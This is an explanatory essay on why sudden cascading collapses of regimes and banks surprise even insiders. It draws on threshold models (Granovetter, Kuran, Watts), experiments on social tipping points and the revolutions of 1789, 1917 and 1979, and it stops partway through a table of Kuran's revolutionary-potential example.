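# Why sudden cascading collapses surprise even the people who cause them

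## What a cascading collapse is, and whom past ones surprised

A cascading collapse is the sudden failure of an institution that needs many people's support to survive, such as a government, an army or a bank. Supporters leave one after another, and each departure makes the next more likely. The Romanov dynasty had ruled Russia for three centuries when crowds gathered in its capital in early 1917, and it lost control of the city within four days. Economists and political scientists have studied such events for decades, partly because the famous ones astonished the people closest to them, including the rulers who lost power and the revolutionaries who had devoted themselves to overthrowing them.

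### The basic vocabulary

A bank run is a simple example of a cascading collapse. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can pay the customers who come on an ordinary day but not all of them at once. Suppose a rumour leads a few depositors to withdraw their money. Others see the queue and must decide whether to join it. One person might join after seeing ten people there, while another might wait for a hundred. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. If the first ten people in the queue draw in someone with a threshold of ten, the queue grows to eleven and can draw in someone with a threshold of eleven. This is a *cascade*, a chain of decisions in which each person who acts makes others more likely to act.

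Suppose that in this town a queue of fewer than 200 tends to shrink, because most people look at it and go home, while a queue of more than 200 tends to grow. Two hundred is then the *tipping point*, the level of participation above which it grows by itself and below which it dies away. The town can settle into either of two *equilibria*, states in which nobody gains by changing their own choice, given what the others do. Either nobody queues and nobody has a reason to start, or everybody queues and nobody dares leave for fear of losing their savings. The town can stay in the calm state for twenty years and then switch to the other within a day, even if the bank and its customers are the same.

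The tipping point depends heavily on *fundamentals*, the underlying condition of a bank or a regime, such as a bank's losses or a regime's loyal forces, as distinct from what people believe about it. If a bank is rich and its customers know it, perhaps no queue is long enough to frighten them, but if half its loans have gone bad and word has spread, a queue of twenty people may be enough.

The *trigger* is the event that starts the cascade, and it is often too small to explain the cascade's size. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) explains why people were on the streets of Petrograd, then the Russian capital, on 23 February 1917 (8 March in the Western calendar). Residents were queuing for food because of rumours of a shortage, a large industrial complex had locked out 20,000 workers, and hundreds of off-duty soldiers were outdoors looking for something to do. As the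 day went on, women left their factories early to march for Women's Day. Earlier strikes and angry queues in Russia had died down, but this time the separate groups merged into a crowd that kept growing.

### What separates it from other endings

Kuran defines a revolution as a fundamental change in the social order that happens quickly, through a massive shift in the political views people express. His definition excludes the palace coup, in which a few officers replace the ruler, the public takes no part and the social order stays much as it was. A coup may still depend on a small cascade among garrison commanders, each waiting to see which way the others go. But only a few people's choices matter, and a ruler with good informers can hope to watch most of them.

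Slow decline differs from cascading collapse for another reason. A company may lose all its customers over thirty years, but each leaves for their own reasons, and one departure does little to hasten the next. A collapse is cascading when people's decisions hasten one another, and this makes it fast.

Long civil wars are harder to classify. Both sides have usually declared themselves, and outsiders can follow the fighting for years. Kuran thought a refined version of his theory could cover regime changes that happen this way, but he set them aside. He compared his interest to that of medical researchers who ask why seemingly healthy people die suddenly of heart attacks. A civil war can also end in a cascade, when soldiers start going home because others have gone. In that case, only the last weeks of the war are a cascading collapse.

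### Four things to be surprised about

The phrase "nobody saw it coming" combines several different mistakes. People can be wrong about whether a collapse will come, when it will come, how fast it will move once it starts, and how far it will go. Someone may be certain that a monarchy will fall and still be astonished that it falls this month. Someone else may recognise a crisis on its first day but expect it to end with a new prime minister, when it ends with the abolition of the monarchy.

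These differences matter in practice, and misjudging the speed of a collapse may harm a ruler most. In 1978 Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, answered growing demonstrations with concessions such as abolishing the Women's Ministry and jailing some of his own former ministers. Over several years, such concessions might have split his opponents. Kuran argues that in a few months the Shah could neither meet the demands being made nor persuade anyone that he meant to.

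### France, 1789

Kuran's evidence on France comes mostly from Alexis de Tocqueville, a politician and historian who published his study of the old regime in 1856. Tocqueville relied almost entirely on documents from before the revolution, including minutes of assemblies, instructions to deputies and confidential government files. This matters because, as he found, French people of every background later tried to hide what they had thought before 1789.

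On that evidence, Louis XVI had no idea that a violent upheaval was near. He regarded the middle class, soon to be the backbone of the revolt, as his strongest base of support. The aristocrats were worried about the crown's encroachment on their own political rights. Disorder in Paris did not alarm the authorities because it was familiar. The King's men tolerated street riots as long as the rioters limited the violence and kept away from certain quarters, which they did. Kuran adds that even Frederick the Great of Prussia, who was famous for his political judgment, had no inkling of trouble in France. This is weaker evidence, since Frederick died in 1786, three years before the Revolution.

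Tocqueville thought that the revolution, "though it took the world by surprise", was the inevitable result of a long process. Both claims can be true if people were surprised by when it broke out and how violent it was. It may also have seemed inevitable to him because he knew the outcome, a bias that Kuran thinks historians can reduce but never quite lose.

### Russia, 1917

The Russian monarchy was known to be weak. Russia had been through a revolution in 1905, followed by strikes, peasant risings and terrorist attacks, and it had suffered enormous losses in the war with Germany. Kuran grants that neither friends nor enemies of Nicholas II thought his power fully secure. What confidence they had rested on the army, because a revolution seemed out of the question without its cooperation and Petrograd held a huge garrison.

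The best-known example is Lenin, then in exile in Switzerland. According to Kuran, Lenin told an audience there in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion. But in *Lecture on the 1905 Revolution*, a talk he gave to young workers in Zurich on 22 January 1917, Lenin (1925) said that Europe was "pregnant with revolution" and that the coming years would bring popular uprisings. What his generation might not live to see was "the decisive battles of this coming revolution", by which he meant a socialist revolution across Europe. He was sure that revolution would come, but much less sure when. The anecdote still holds in a narrower sense, since nothing in the lecture hints that the Tsar would fall in less than eight weeks. Kuran also notes that the Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, the rival wings of Russian Marxism, were unprepared for the Tsar's fall even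 in Petrograd itself.

The evidence from the last days is better because people wrote it down at the time. Three days before the dynasty fell, the British ambassador cabled to his foreign minister, "Some disorders occurred to-day, but nothing serious". A day later, the Tsarina Alexandra dismissed the general strike in the capital as "a hooligan movement" of young people shouting that there was no bread. She supposed that they would have stayed home if the weather had been very cold. The Tsar apparently believed until his last day in power that the movement was too weak to succeed.

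The ambassador's sentence may well have been accurate about that day. Disorders of that size had often faded away, and he could not have seen from the street that these would not. Then the troops' conduct changed. Many of the regiments that normally guarded the capital were at the front, and discipline broke down among the recruits who had replaced them once they met the crowds.

On 15 March the American ambassador, Francis, sent a cable to Washington after four days in which he could send nothing. The old order had fallen since his previous cable. In *The Ambassador in Russia (Francis) to the Secretary of State*, he reported that the revolutionists had "absolute control in Petrograd" and that most if not all of the regiments ordered to the city had joined them.

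### Iran, 1979

Iran offers the fullest record, because the United States had a great deal at stake in the Shah's rule and has since declassified much of what its officials wrote about him. *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* (Byrne, 2019), a survey of those papers, begins with a State Department analysis from about two years before the Shah fled the country in January 1979. The analysis forecast "relatively clear sailing until at least the mid-1980s" and described the Shah as in fine health, though he had cancer.

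Kuran's main example is a CIA study from September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fell, which judged his position very secure and the first demonstrations a minor matter for the police. Kuran relied on a secondhand account, but later work supports it. *Policy, Perception, and Misperception* (Balzer 2019) reports that a long CIA study from 1977 predicted the Shah would last well into the 1980s, and that in August 1978 the agency still concluded that Iran was not in a revolutionary "or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation". In September 1978, about four months before he fell, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought he was likely to stay actively in power for another ten years, according to Lim's *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*.

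People inside Iranian politics also failed to foresee the revolution. In May 1978 the Empress Farah asked who "this Khomeini" was. In June the Shah still took the demonstrators for a fanatical fringe with no wider appeal, and the leaders of Tudeh, the pro-Soviet communist party, agreed with him. Even Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the revolution from abroad, had private doubts. In public he insisted that the monarchy was about to collapse, but in the spring of 1978 he told close associates that the Shah would manage to contain the unrest. As late as December his lieutenants were looking for a country to take him in when his French visa expired the following April.

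The accounts of Khomeini's doubts deserve some caution because they come from books published after his victory. They are still more convincing than most such recollections, since a triumphant movement would not want to remember its leader's doubts. Kuran's evidence about Moscow is weaker. He infers that the Soviet Union expected the Shah to survive from the fact that it did not withdraw its support until his last few weeks. But governments often go on dealing with a ruler they expect to fall, if only because they have nobody else to deal with.

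Some officials also saw that the Shah was in danger. The House Intelligence Committee's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence, November 1978* traces warnings back to January 1978, when a daily intelligence summary noted that his Islamic opponents were in their strongest position since 1963. By September, Byrne's documents show, officials drafting a national intelligence estimate acknowledged that the dynasty might not last many months without major concessions. In October Henry Precht, the State Department's Iran specialist, gave British officials a gloomy forecast, but both they and his own superiors thought he was badly wrong. Ambassador William Sullivan came to share his pessimism in November.

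Much of this reporting never reached senior policymakers, or they ignored it. According to Balzer, who draws on a review that the political scientist Robert Jervis helped write for the CIA after the revolution, analysts who did read the reporting assumed that the Shah would use force if his throne were truly in danger. Because he had not, they concluded that the danger could not be great. Only a crisis that gravely threatened the regime could have changed their minds. Their assumption also rested on a misreading of history. When troops fired on Khomeini's followers in 1963, the prime minister had given the order while the Shah kept out of the way.

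### The limits of the record

Kuran chose these three revolutions because they had surprised people. He later added the fall of communist governments across Eastern Europe in 1989 for the same reason. *Now out of Never* (Kuran, 1991) found that it had surprised leaders and participants as well as observers. Because he selected these cases for surprise, they cannot show how often collapses are surprising, let alone how often a regime that looks secure is about to fall. Diplomatic archives must hold thousands of forecasts that a government would survive the year, most of them correct, but people rarely quote them.

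Still, four cases are enough to show that thin staffing, bad sources and carelessness can't fully explain the surprise. The CIA's assessment centre had only four full-time Iran analysts, according to Lim, and American officials had few contacts outside the Shah's court. But Khomeini was surprised too, though he had followers throughout the opposition and was organising the strikes himself. Louis XVI and Nicholas II, who lost their thrones and then their lives, both had police forces whose work was to find out who was disloyal. Their opponents had every reason to look for the moment when the regime would give way. Why did good information and high stakes help them so little?

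## How one person's threshold can decide the size of a crowd

Sudden collapses can surprise people even without secrecy or carelessness. A police chief who knew the average attitude in the capital exactly could not always predict whether a disturbance would end with one broken window or with the whole city in the streets. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed why in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, using a model of a riot simple enough to work through on paper.

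### Two nearly identical crowds

In a crowd of a hundred people where a riot might start, each person chooses whether to join. Joining gets safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. Someone who is angry and has little to lose from an arrest needs few companions, while a shopkeeper with a family may need eighty. Granovetter sums up these risks and benefits in one number, a person's threshold, which is how many others must be rioting before that person joins. He calls people with a threshold of zero instigators, because they will riot alone.

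Suppose a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, then the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins. The chain continues until all hundred are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. Two people now have threshold 2, and each is waiting for a second rioter, so the riot ends with one participant.

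The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, a difference too small for a survey to detect. Granovetter imagines newspaper reports that describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a demented troublemaker watched by a group of solid citizens. Both reports would attribute the outcome to the character of the people present, though 99 of the 100 were the same in both crowds.

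### The general rule

The same reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. Let r be the share of the crowd taking part at a given moment, and let F(x) be the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. At the next step, everyone with a threshold at or below r takes part, so

next participation = F(current participation), or r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

If 60 percent of the crowd have joined, and 70 percent have thresholds of 60 percent or less, then 70 percent will be rioting at the next step. The share rioting, r, stops changing when F(r) = r, because the people taking part are then exactly those with thresholds of r or less.

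A graph can show this, with the share rioting now on the horizontal axis, F, the share who will riot next, on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. The riot grows where the curve for F lies above the diagonal. Where the curve lies below it, the riot is larger than the crowd's thresholds can support, and it shrinks if people leave once the share rioting falls below their thresholds. In Granovetter's simplest version, nobody can leave. The equilibria are the points where the curve meets the diagonal.

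There are two kinds of crossing. If the curve goes from above the diagonal to below it, reading from left to right, the crossing is a resting point, because a riot slightly larger than this shrinks back to it and one slightly smaller grows towards it. If the curve goes from below to above, the crossing is a tipping point. The queue of 200 outside the bank in the earlier example is at a tipping point.

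In a crowd of a hundred people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds have thresholds between 15 and 35. The cumulative curve meets the diagonal, where the share of people willing to riot equals the share already rioting, at just under 1 percent, about 14 percent and almost exactly 100 percent. Without an outside push, this crowd stays quiet indefinitely. If something puts 20 rioters in the square at once, the following steps give 31, 72 and 100. If 10 people start rioting instead, the number falls to 7, 3 and 2, then settles at about one.

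### Same average, different spread

Granovetter then kept the average threshold at 25 and changed only the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's thresholds differed. As he raised it from zero, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2, it jumped to nearly 100.

Applying the rule step by step to one crowd on each side of the jump gives these numbers of rioters:

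| Step | Standard deviation 12 | Standard deviation 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 9 | 4 | 23 |
| 10 | 4 | 45 |
| 11 | 4 | 94 |
| 12 | 4 | 100 |

The two crowds look much alike for the first few steps. The second takes nine steps to reach 23 people, then only three more to include everyone else. An ambassador reporting home after the sixth step would have correctly counted ten people in the street, and might have added that the situation was not serious.

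Widening the spread has this effect because it puts more people at both ends of the bell curve. The extra people with very low thresholds get the riot going, and by the time the extra people with high thresholds matter, the riot is large enough to attract nearly all of them. On the graph, the low resting point and the tipping point move towards each other as the spread widens. They meet and disappear at a spread of 12.2, and beyond that the riot grows until almost everyone has joined. Granovetter admits that he has no sociological explanation for such an abrupt break, which follows from the geometry. He thinks observers would never trace such a large effect to such a small cause.

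A forecaster who knew only the average threshold would have to make the same prediction for both crowds, and would be badly wrong about one of them. A crowd that is more willing to riot on average can even be less likely to do so. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone has a threshold of one. All its members are eager to riot, but they wait in frustration because nobody will go first. The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 is far less eager on average, yet everyone in it riots.

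Chance in who turns up makes a riot's size even harder to predict. Suppose a city's people have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, and crowds of a hundred gather at random. By Granovetter's calculation, 37 percent of these crowds will contain no instigator, and another 14 percent will contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1 percent. So just over half the crowds will produce one rioter or none, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that mirrored the city exactly. Two cities with identical populations can therefore have different histories of rioting by chance, and a historian could find no reason for the difference.

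He uses this to reinterpret a study of American racial disorders between 1961 and 1968, in which the sociologist Seymour Spilerman found that little about a city predicted its riots except the size of its Black population and, much less strongly, its region. If every gathering has a 10 percent chance of becoming a large riot, a city with one gathering has a 90 percent chance of avoiding one, while a city with ten has a 35 percent chance. A larger community may therefore have had more riots because it had more gatherings, even if it was no angrier.

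### What changes when people see only their friends

Granovetter's basic model assumes that everyone can see everyone else. He also tried giving friends extra weight. Suppose that 48 people out of 100 are rioting, and that a man with a threshold of 50 percent counts each friend as two people. If 15 of his 20 friends there have joined, he counts 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. If everyone there were a stranger, he would count 48 percent and stay out. When Granovetter's team simulated many such patterns of friendship, the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 usually ended with one rioter, because the next person needed did not join. The crowd missing its person with threshold 1 seldom got beyond five or ten rioters.

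Friendships also determine what people know about each other's thresholds. Suppose Anna, Ben, Carl and Dina will each protest only if sure that at least three of the four will, counting themselves, and each knows only the thresholds of his or her own friends. If their friendships form a ring, Anna is friends with Ben and Dina, who are not friends with each other. Anna knows that both would protest in a group of three. But she also knows that Ben doesn't know Dina's threshold, and she doesn't know Carl's, so she can't tell whether Ben can count on him. She stays at home, and the others do too, for the same reason. If the same number of friendships were arranged so that Anna, Ben and Carl all knew one another and Dina knew only Anna, the willingness of the first three would be common knowledge among them, meaning that each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Those three would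 protest, even though nobody's threshold had changed.

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, simulated much larger networks in which each person watches a handful of randomly chosen neighbours and acts once a certain fraction of them have acted. If that fraction is 18 percent, one active neighbour is enough to move someone who has five neighbours, since one in five is 20 percent, but not someone who has six. Watts calls people vulnerable if one active neighbour is enough to move them. A single initial act can spread across the network only if the vulnerable people form a connected cluster that reaches through a large part of it. Once that cluster has acted, the others act too because they see several active neighbours instead of one.

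Large cascades therefore need a moderate number of ties. With too few, the network falls into separate pieces and a disturbance cannot spread between them. With too many, hardly anyone responds to a single neighbour. Just inside this upper limit, where people had about six neighbours on average, Watts gave a network of 1,000 people a thousand small shocks. Nearly all died out immediately. One spread through the entire network, and nothing about it beforehand set it apart from the other 999. Louis XVI's officials had a similar record to judge from, having watched one Paris riot after another subside.

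Watching the best-connected people for the start of a large cascade helps only in some networks. In sparse networks, a person with many ties is far more likely than an average person to start one. In dense networks, where nearly everyone has a similar number of ties, ordinary people start most large cascades because they far outnumber the best-connected. Watts also found that more varied thresholds made a network easier to set off, as in Granovetter's crowd, while a more uneven distribution of ties made it harder to set off at random.

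Ties can also form during the event. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (Aguilar-Velázquez, Boyer and Boyer, 2025) simulates an uprising inspired by Tunisia's in 2010–11, in which two rebels who both knew a third rebel could become linked. These new links made the revolt grow much more abruptly. With them, the government also had to repress harder than before to regain control, because the larger network partly survived. The simulation shows a possible mechanism but does not test it, because the researchers had no data on individual Tunisians' thresholds.

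### People who don't keep to their thresholds

In Granovetter's model, each person joins a riot exactly when the crowd reaches his or her threshold. Macy and Evtushenko relaxed this assumption by making a person's chance of taking part rise smoothly as the crowd approaches the threshold. The chance is 50 percent at the threshold, about 45 percent when the crowd is one percentage point short, and about 2 percent when it is twenty points short. Averaged over all levels of participation, people depart from Granovetter's rule about 3 percent of the time.

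They then drew 100 random crowds of 100 people at Granovetter's critical point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds ended with nearly everyone taking part, and the others failed. When people were slightly erratic, the crowds converged on full participation within about 25 steps, and crowds of 1,000 did so in ten. The outcome remained hard to predict only in groups of ten, even after 100 steps.

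A large crowd always has many people just short of their thresholds, and sooner or later one of them joins anyway, filling the gap that would have stopped the riot. In the crowd with nobody at threshold 1, two people are one rioter short of their thresholds, and each has almost an even chance of joining at every step. The one missing person in Granovetter's example is therefore a real obstacle in a village meeting but probably a small one in a city, and a forecaster who knew the average attitude would do better than his model implies.

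However, Macy and Evtushenko found that erratic behaviour makes forecasting harder in groups whose thresholds are too high for a riot to start by Granovetter's rule. In these groups, a person who acts against his or her own calculation can become what they call a spontaneous instigator, and the crowd sometimes follows. They suggest that this may help explain surprises such as the Arab uprisings and the end of the Soviet Union. In their simulations, erratic people never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded. They suspect that when a mobilisation fails unexpectedly, the cause is more often who happened to be there than erratic behaviour.

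Their argument depends on each person's erratic behaviour being independent of everyone else's, so that the deviations average out. Real deviations often happen together. The Tsarina thought cold weather would have kept the Petrograd strikers at home. Weather affects everyone at once, as do rumours and public holidays, so a large population doesn't smooth out such shocks.

### Running history eight times

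Nobody can rerun a revolution from the same starting point to see whether it would succeed again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran the equivalent test on pop songs. They built a website with 48 songs by bands unknown to their visitors, who could listen to, rate and download each song. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight separate "worlds", where visitors also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All counts began at zero.

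The team ran the experiment twice, with 7,149 people and then 7,192, so about 700 people entered each world each time. In the first run, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the visitors who saw download counts saw the songs ranked by popularity, which made other people's choices harder to overlook.

In both runs, all eight worlds had bigger hits and bigger flops than the independent group, which chose without seeing any counts. A song's share of the downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, and it varied even more in the second run. More information about the songs or the listeners would not have removed this difference, because the songs were the same in every world and the listeners were assigned at random from the same pool. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. By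 that measure, the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

Quality here acted something like fundamentals, ruling out some outcomes but leaving a wide range open. The result also bears on Tocqueville's sense that the French Revolution had been inevitable. People's tastes appeared to agree within any one world, so a critic in each world could have explained after the fact why its top song had to win, even when the top songs differed.

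*Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 people, reversed the true popularity ranking of songs and showed visitors the false one. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the reversal did not last across the market as a whole. People can evidently start a cascade because of a false belief about others.

However, downloading an unpopular song carries no risk, while rioting alone can put a person in prison for years. The typical visitor listened to one song and downloaded none. Song position may have caused some of the effect in the second run, since people tend to click on what is at the top of a list. The experiment is strong evidence that social influence makes outcomes less predictable, but weaker evidence about situations where being in the minority is dangerous.

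### Committed minorities

Being in the minority did cost people money in an experiment that Centola, Becker and colleagues reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired members at random and showed each pair a photograph of a face. Both people typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Nobody knew the size of the group or saw what other pairs were doing. Every group soon settled on a single name.

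The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. The confederates' share of the group varied from just over 15 percent to 31 percent. When it was 21 percent or less, the old name survived, and on average only 6 percent of the ordinary members were using the new one by the end. When it was 25 percent or more, most ordinary members switched. In one pair of groups that differed by a single confederate, most ordinary members switched only in the group with the extra one.

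To explain how a quarter of a group could move the rest, Centola and colleagues assumed that people choose the name that would have paid best in their recent meetings. The players behaved as if they remembered about twelve. By chance, someone occasionally meets mostly confederates during that stretch and switches to the new name, which makes others slightly more likely to meet someone using it. If there are too few confederates, these converts switch back before others join them. The researchers calculated that the tipping point is 24.3 percent confederates in large populations, and lower when people have shorter memories.

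The researchers say plainly that the 25 percent figure is not a law of social change, though people often repeat it as one. It depends on the payoffs, on memory and on a setting in which anyone could meet anyone. The confederates were also following instructions, so the experiment shows what happens once a quarter of a group refuses to give way, but not how a population comes to have that many people who refuse.

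### When the pioneers are volunteers

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) left it to participants to decide who would switch first. They divided 1,020 students into 54 "societies", nearly all with 20 members. In every round, the computer paired students at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, members began to earn more from green, until everyone did. But a pair who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger for the member whose colour was rarer in the society. Switching first was therefore expensive, even when everyone would have gained if the whole society had switched.

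Because the researchers set the payoffs, they could calculate the tipping point. If b is the gain from one's preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty, then

tipping point = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

If the gain is worth 14 percent of the penalty, the tipping point is 43 percent of the society. If it is worth 40 percent, the tipping point falls to 30 percent. An individual's threshold can be lower, because some people believe that their switching will make others switch sooner. That threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b/p, where b is the gain, p is the penalty and γ is the number of rounds by which the person expects to speed up the change. When the tipping point is 30 percent, someone who expects to speed up the change by one and a half rounds will go first. When it is 43 percent, they must expect to speed it up by more than six.

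The model predicted that societies would abandon blue if the tipping point was below about 35 percent and keep it otherwise. All six societies with a tipping point of 43 percent kept blue, to their own loss. All six with a tipping point of 30 percent abandoned it, as did five of the six at 23 percent. In the other six, the members chose the penalty themselves and set it so high that the tipping point averaged 40 percent. Only one of those societies changed. The model was right about 23 of the 24 societies.

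That record is impressive, and the researchers also fitted the model to half of the conditions and successfully predicted the others. But prediction is hard near the jump, and most of these societies were far from the critical value, where Granovetter's reasoning also suggests that prediction should be easy.

In other versions, Andreoni and colleagues kept the tipping point at 43 percent and tried to change what people expected of one another. Five societies out of six switched after an opinion poll in which members could state their preferred colour. Four out of six switched when members received public information about what most people in other societies preferred. When members could see each other's choices instantly, only one society switched and there were fewer attempts, apparently because would-be pioneers saw that nearly everyone else was sticking with blue. Pioneers tended to be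 more willing to take risks and less inclined to conform. Most pioneers would have earned more if everybody had kept to blue throughout.

### From groups of twenty to whole societies

The experiments support the theory's general pattern better than any particular number in it. Two quite different coordination games produced a sudden change in outcome over a narrow range, and the model that Andreoni and colleagues used also gives the right result for all of Centola's groups. Participants in both games could see and trust the rewards. The students earned $36.10 on average and faced no risk of physical harm.

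The payoffs are the hardest part of the experiment to apply to a real revolt. Researchers choose b and p in the laboratory, but nobody in a revolt knows them precisely, and p can change within an afternoon if soldiers fire or refuse to. Granovetter allowed for such changes, pointing out that the arrival of police makes rioting riskier and, for some people, more attractive, so a crowd's thresholds can shift during the riot.

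According to one analysis that Granovetter cites, the 1965 riot in the Watts district of Los Angeles consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days. A city is so large and spread out that it is more like many loosely connected crowds than a single crowd in a square. Macy and Evtushenko's result about large groups may therefore apply to the city as a whole, or only to each small crowd, where the outcome still depends mostly on chance.

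The best early test of the threshold model outside a laboratory concerned family planning. David Dozier, whose 1977 dissertation Granovetter describes, had records of the month in which each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted contraception. He treated the order of adoption as a measure of thresholds, used 18 villages to work out which kinds of women adopted early, and then predicted the course of adoption in the other five. When his equations explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the threshold model did worse than ordinary statistics. Above that, it did far better, and many of its predictions were nearly perfect. Granovetter cautions that Dozier could not have measured some of the variables in advance. Dozier also had 18 villages to learn from, and the women had less reason than a dictator's subjects to hide what they would do if others went first.

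## How hidden opposition makes a weak regime look strong

Under a dictatorship, few people will admit that they would join a protest if enough others did. Many praise the government in public and curse it at home. Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for cases where social or political pressure leads people to show a *public preference* that differs from their *private preference*, the one they would express in a secret ballot. His 1989 article builds a threshold model around this behaviour, in which a country can be close to revolution while nobody is protesting.

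### The greengrocer's sign

The Czech playwright Václav Havel described this behaviour in *The Power of the Powerless*, his 1978 essay on life under communism. A greengrocer puts a sign in his window, among the onions and carrots, that calls on the workers of the world to unite. He doesn't much care whether they do. Head office sent him the sign with the vegetables, he has displayed such signs for years, and he could get into trouble if he didn't. His customers barely notice it, and they hang similar signs where they work.

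Havel then imagines that the greengrocer stops putting up the sign. He loses his post as manager, his pay falls, and his children may not get into university. Most of the people who punish him have nothing against him. They do it because they are afraid of what will happen to them if they don't, and he used to put up the sign for the same reason.

A foreign diplomat walking down this street would see a sign of loyalty in every window, and so would the greengrocer. He knows his own sign is insincere, but he cannot tell how many of the others are.

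### What each person weighs

Kuran places every possible political order on a line from 0 to 1. The government stands at 0, the opposition at 1, and neither will compromise. Each person has a private preference, x, on that line, so someone with x = 0.9 wants nearly everything the opposition wants. Committed activists have already chosen their side. Everyone else must decide which side to support in public, based on two considerations.

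One is reputation, meaning the rewards and punishments that follow from a public stand, such as promotion, arrest or the company of friends. Each side can offer more as its support grows. The other is integrity. People dislike misstating their views, and they dislike it more the further they have to depart from them. A person sides with the opposition when

O(Se) + N(x) > L(1 − Se) + N(1 − x).

Se is the share of people everyone expects to side with the opposition, and 1 − Se is the share expected to stay loyal. O is the reward for opposing, L is the reward for loyalty, and N is the satisfaction of speaking honestly, which is greatest when a person's public stand matches their private view.

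Suppose that N(x) equals x, and take a woman with a private preference of 0.8. Honesty is worth 0.8 to her if she backs the opposition and 0.2 if she backs the government, so it favours the opposition by 0.6. She stays loyal while the other rewards for loyalty exceed those for dissent by 0.9. If the opposition grows until that gap falls to 0.5, she changes sides, though her opinion of the government has not changed.

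The *threshold function*, x(Se), gives the private preference at which a person would be indifferent between the two sides, for each level of expected opposition. Everyone with a private preference above this cut-off joins the opposition. In the example, the cut-off is 0.95 when the reward for loyalty is 0.9 larger than the reward for dissent, and 0.75 when it is 0.5 larger. The cut-off falls as expected opposition rises, because dissenters then face smaller penalties and have more company.

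The greengrocer's sign has almost no influence on who governs, so the hope of changing the country plays no part in his decision, however much he cares about the outcome. The economist Gordon Tullock had already built a theory of revolution on personal gains and losses, but he left out integrity, so his theory implies that people should switch as soon as the opposition offers the better deal. Kuran points out that the Shah's supporters did not all switch at once, and that some held out at great risk even after he had fallen. Kuran's model explains this if the holdouts were the people who liked the Shah most, since they would have found it hardest to pretend otherwise. That is plausible, though nobody had measured their private views beforehand.

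The model also leaves out differences in temperament, because it gives everyone the same rewards and the same dislike of lying. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an August 2024 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran put more weight on courage, which varies from person to person. The first person to criticise a regime doesn't know whether anyone will follow, and the second doesn't know whether there will be a third.

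### From one person to a whole country

To find the size of the opposition, the model also needs the distribution of private views. Let g(x) be the share of people whose private preference is higher than x. Kuran weights people by their influence, so that a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village. Then

S = g(x(Se)),

where S is the actual share of people who side with the opposition. The formula works from the inside out. People expect a certain level of opposition, Se. That expectation sets the cut-off, x(Se). The function g gives the share of people above the cut-off, and they are the ones who come out against the government.

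The country is in equilibrium when S equals Se, because the opposition is then as large as everyone expected. Granovetter's rule for riots has the same form, except that his rioters respond to the crowd they see and Kuran's citizens to the crowd they expect. A rumour or a foreign broadcast can therefore move Kuran's citizens before any crowd has formed.

In Kuran's first example country, 70 percent of people have private preferences above 0.25, but only 20 percent have preferences above 0.5. Suppose everyone expects 70 percent of the country to oppose the government publicly. The cut-off for joining the opposition is then 0.5, so only 20 percent join. People see that they overestimated the opposition and lower their expectations, which raises the cut-off and sends more of them back to the government's side. This continues until nobody publicly opposes the government, because zero is the only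 expected level of opposition that matches the level it produces.

### Three quiet years

Kuran then changes the country in two steps. His diagrams have no dates, but it helps to imagine that they show the same country in 1960, 1970 and 1980. The first is the country just described.

By 1970, private views have moved towards the opposition, perhaps because of an economic downturn, or because people have seen on television how other countries are governed. There are now three equilibria. At zero opposition, everybody is loyal because everybody expects loyalty. At 80 percent, the opposition is large enough to sustain itself. The third equilibrium, at an expected opposition of 50 percent, is the tipping point between them.

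By 1980 the opposition also rewards its followers better, perhaps with money from abroad, so the cut-off is lower at every level of expected support. The tipping point has dropped to 20 percent, and beyond it the opposition grows until it includes everyone.

Kuran combines these changes in one number, which he calls *revolutionary potential*:

revolutionary potential = (size of the shift if a revolution happens − jump in expected opposition needed to start it) ÷ largest shift possible.

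The largest shift possible is 1, from no opposition to unanimous opposition.

| Year | Public opposition | Tipping point | Opposition after a revolution | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0 | none | none possible | 0 |
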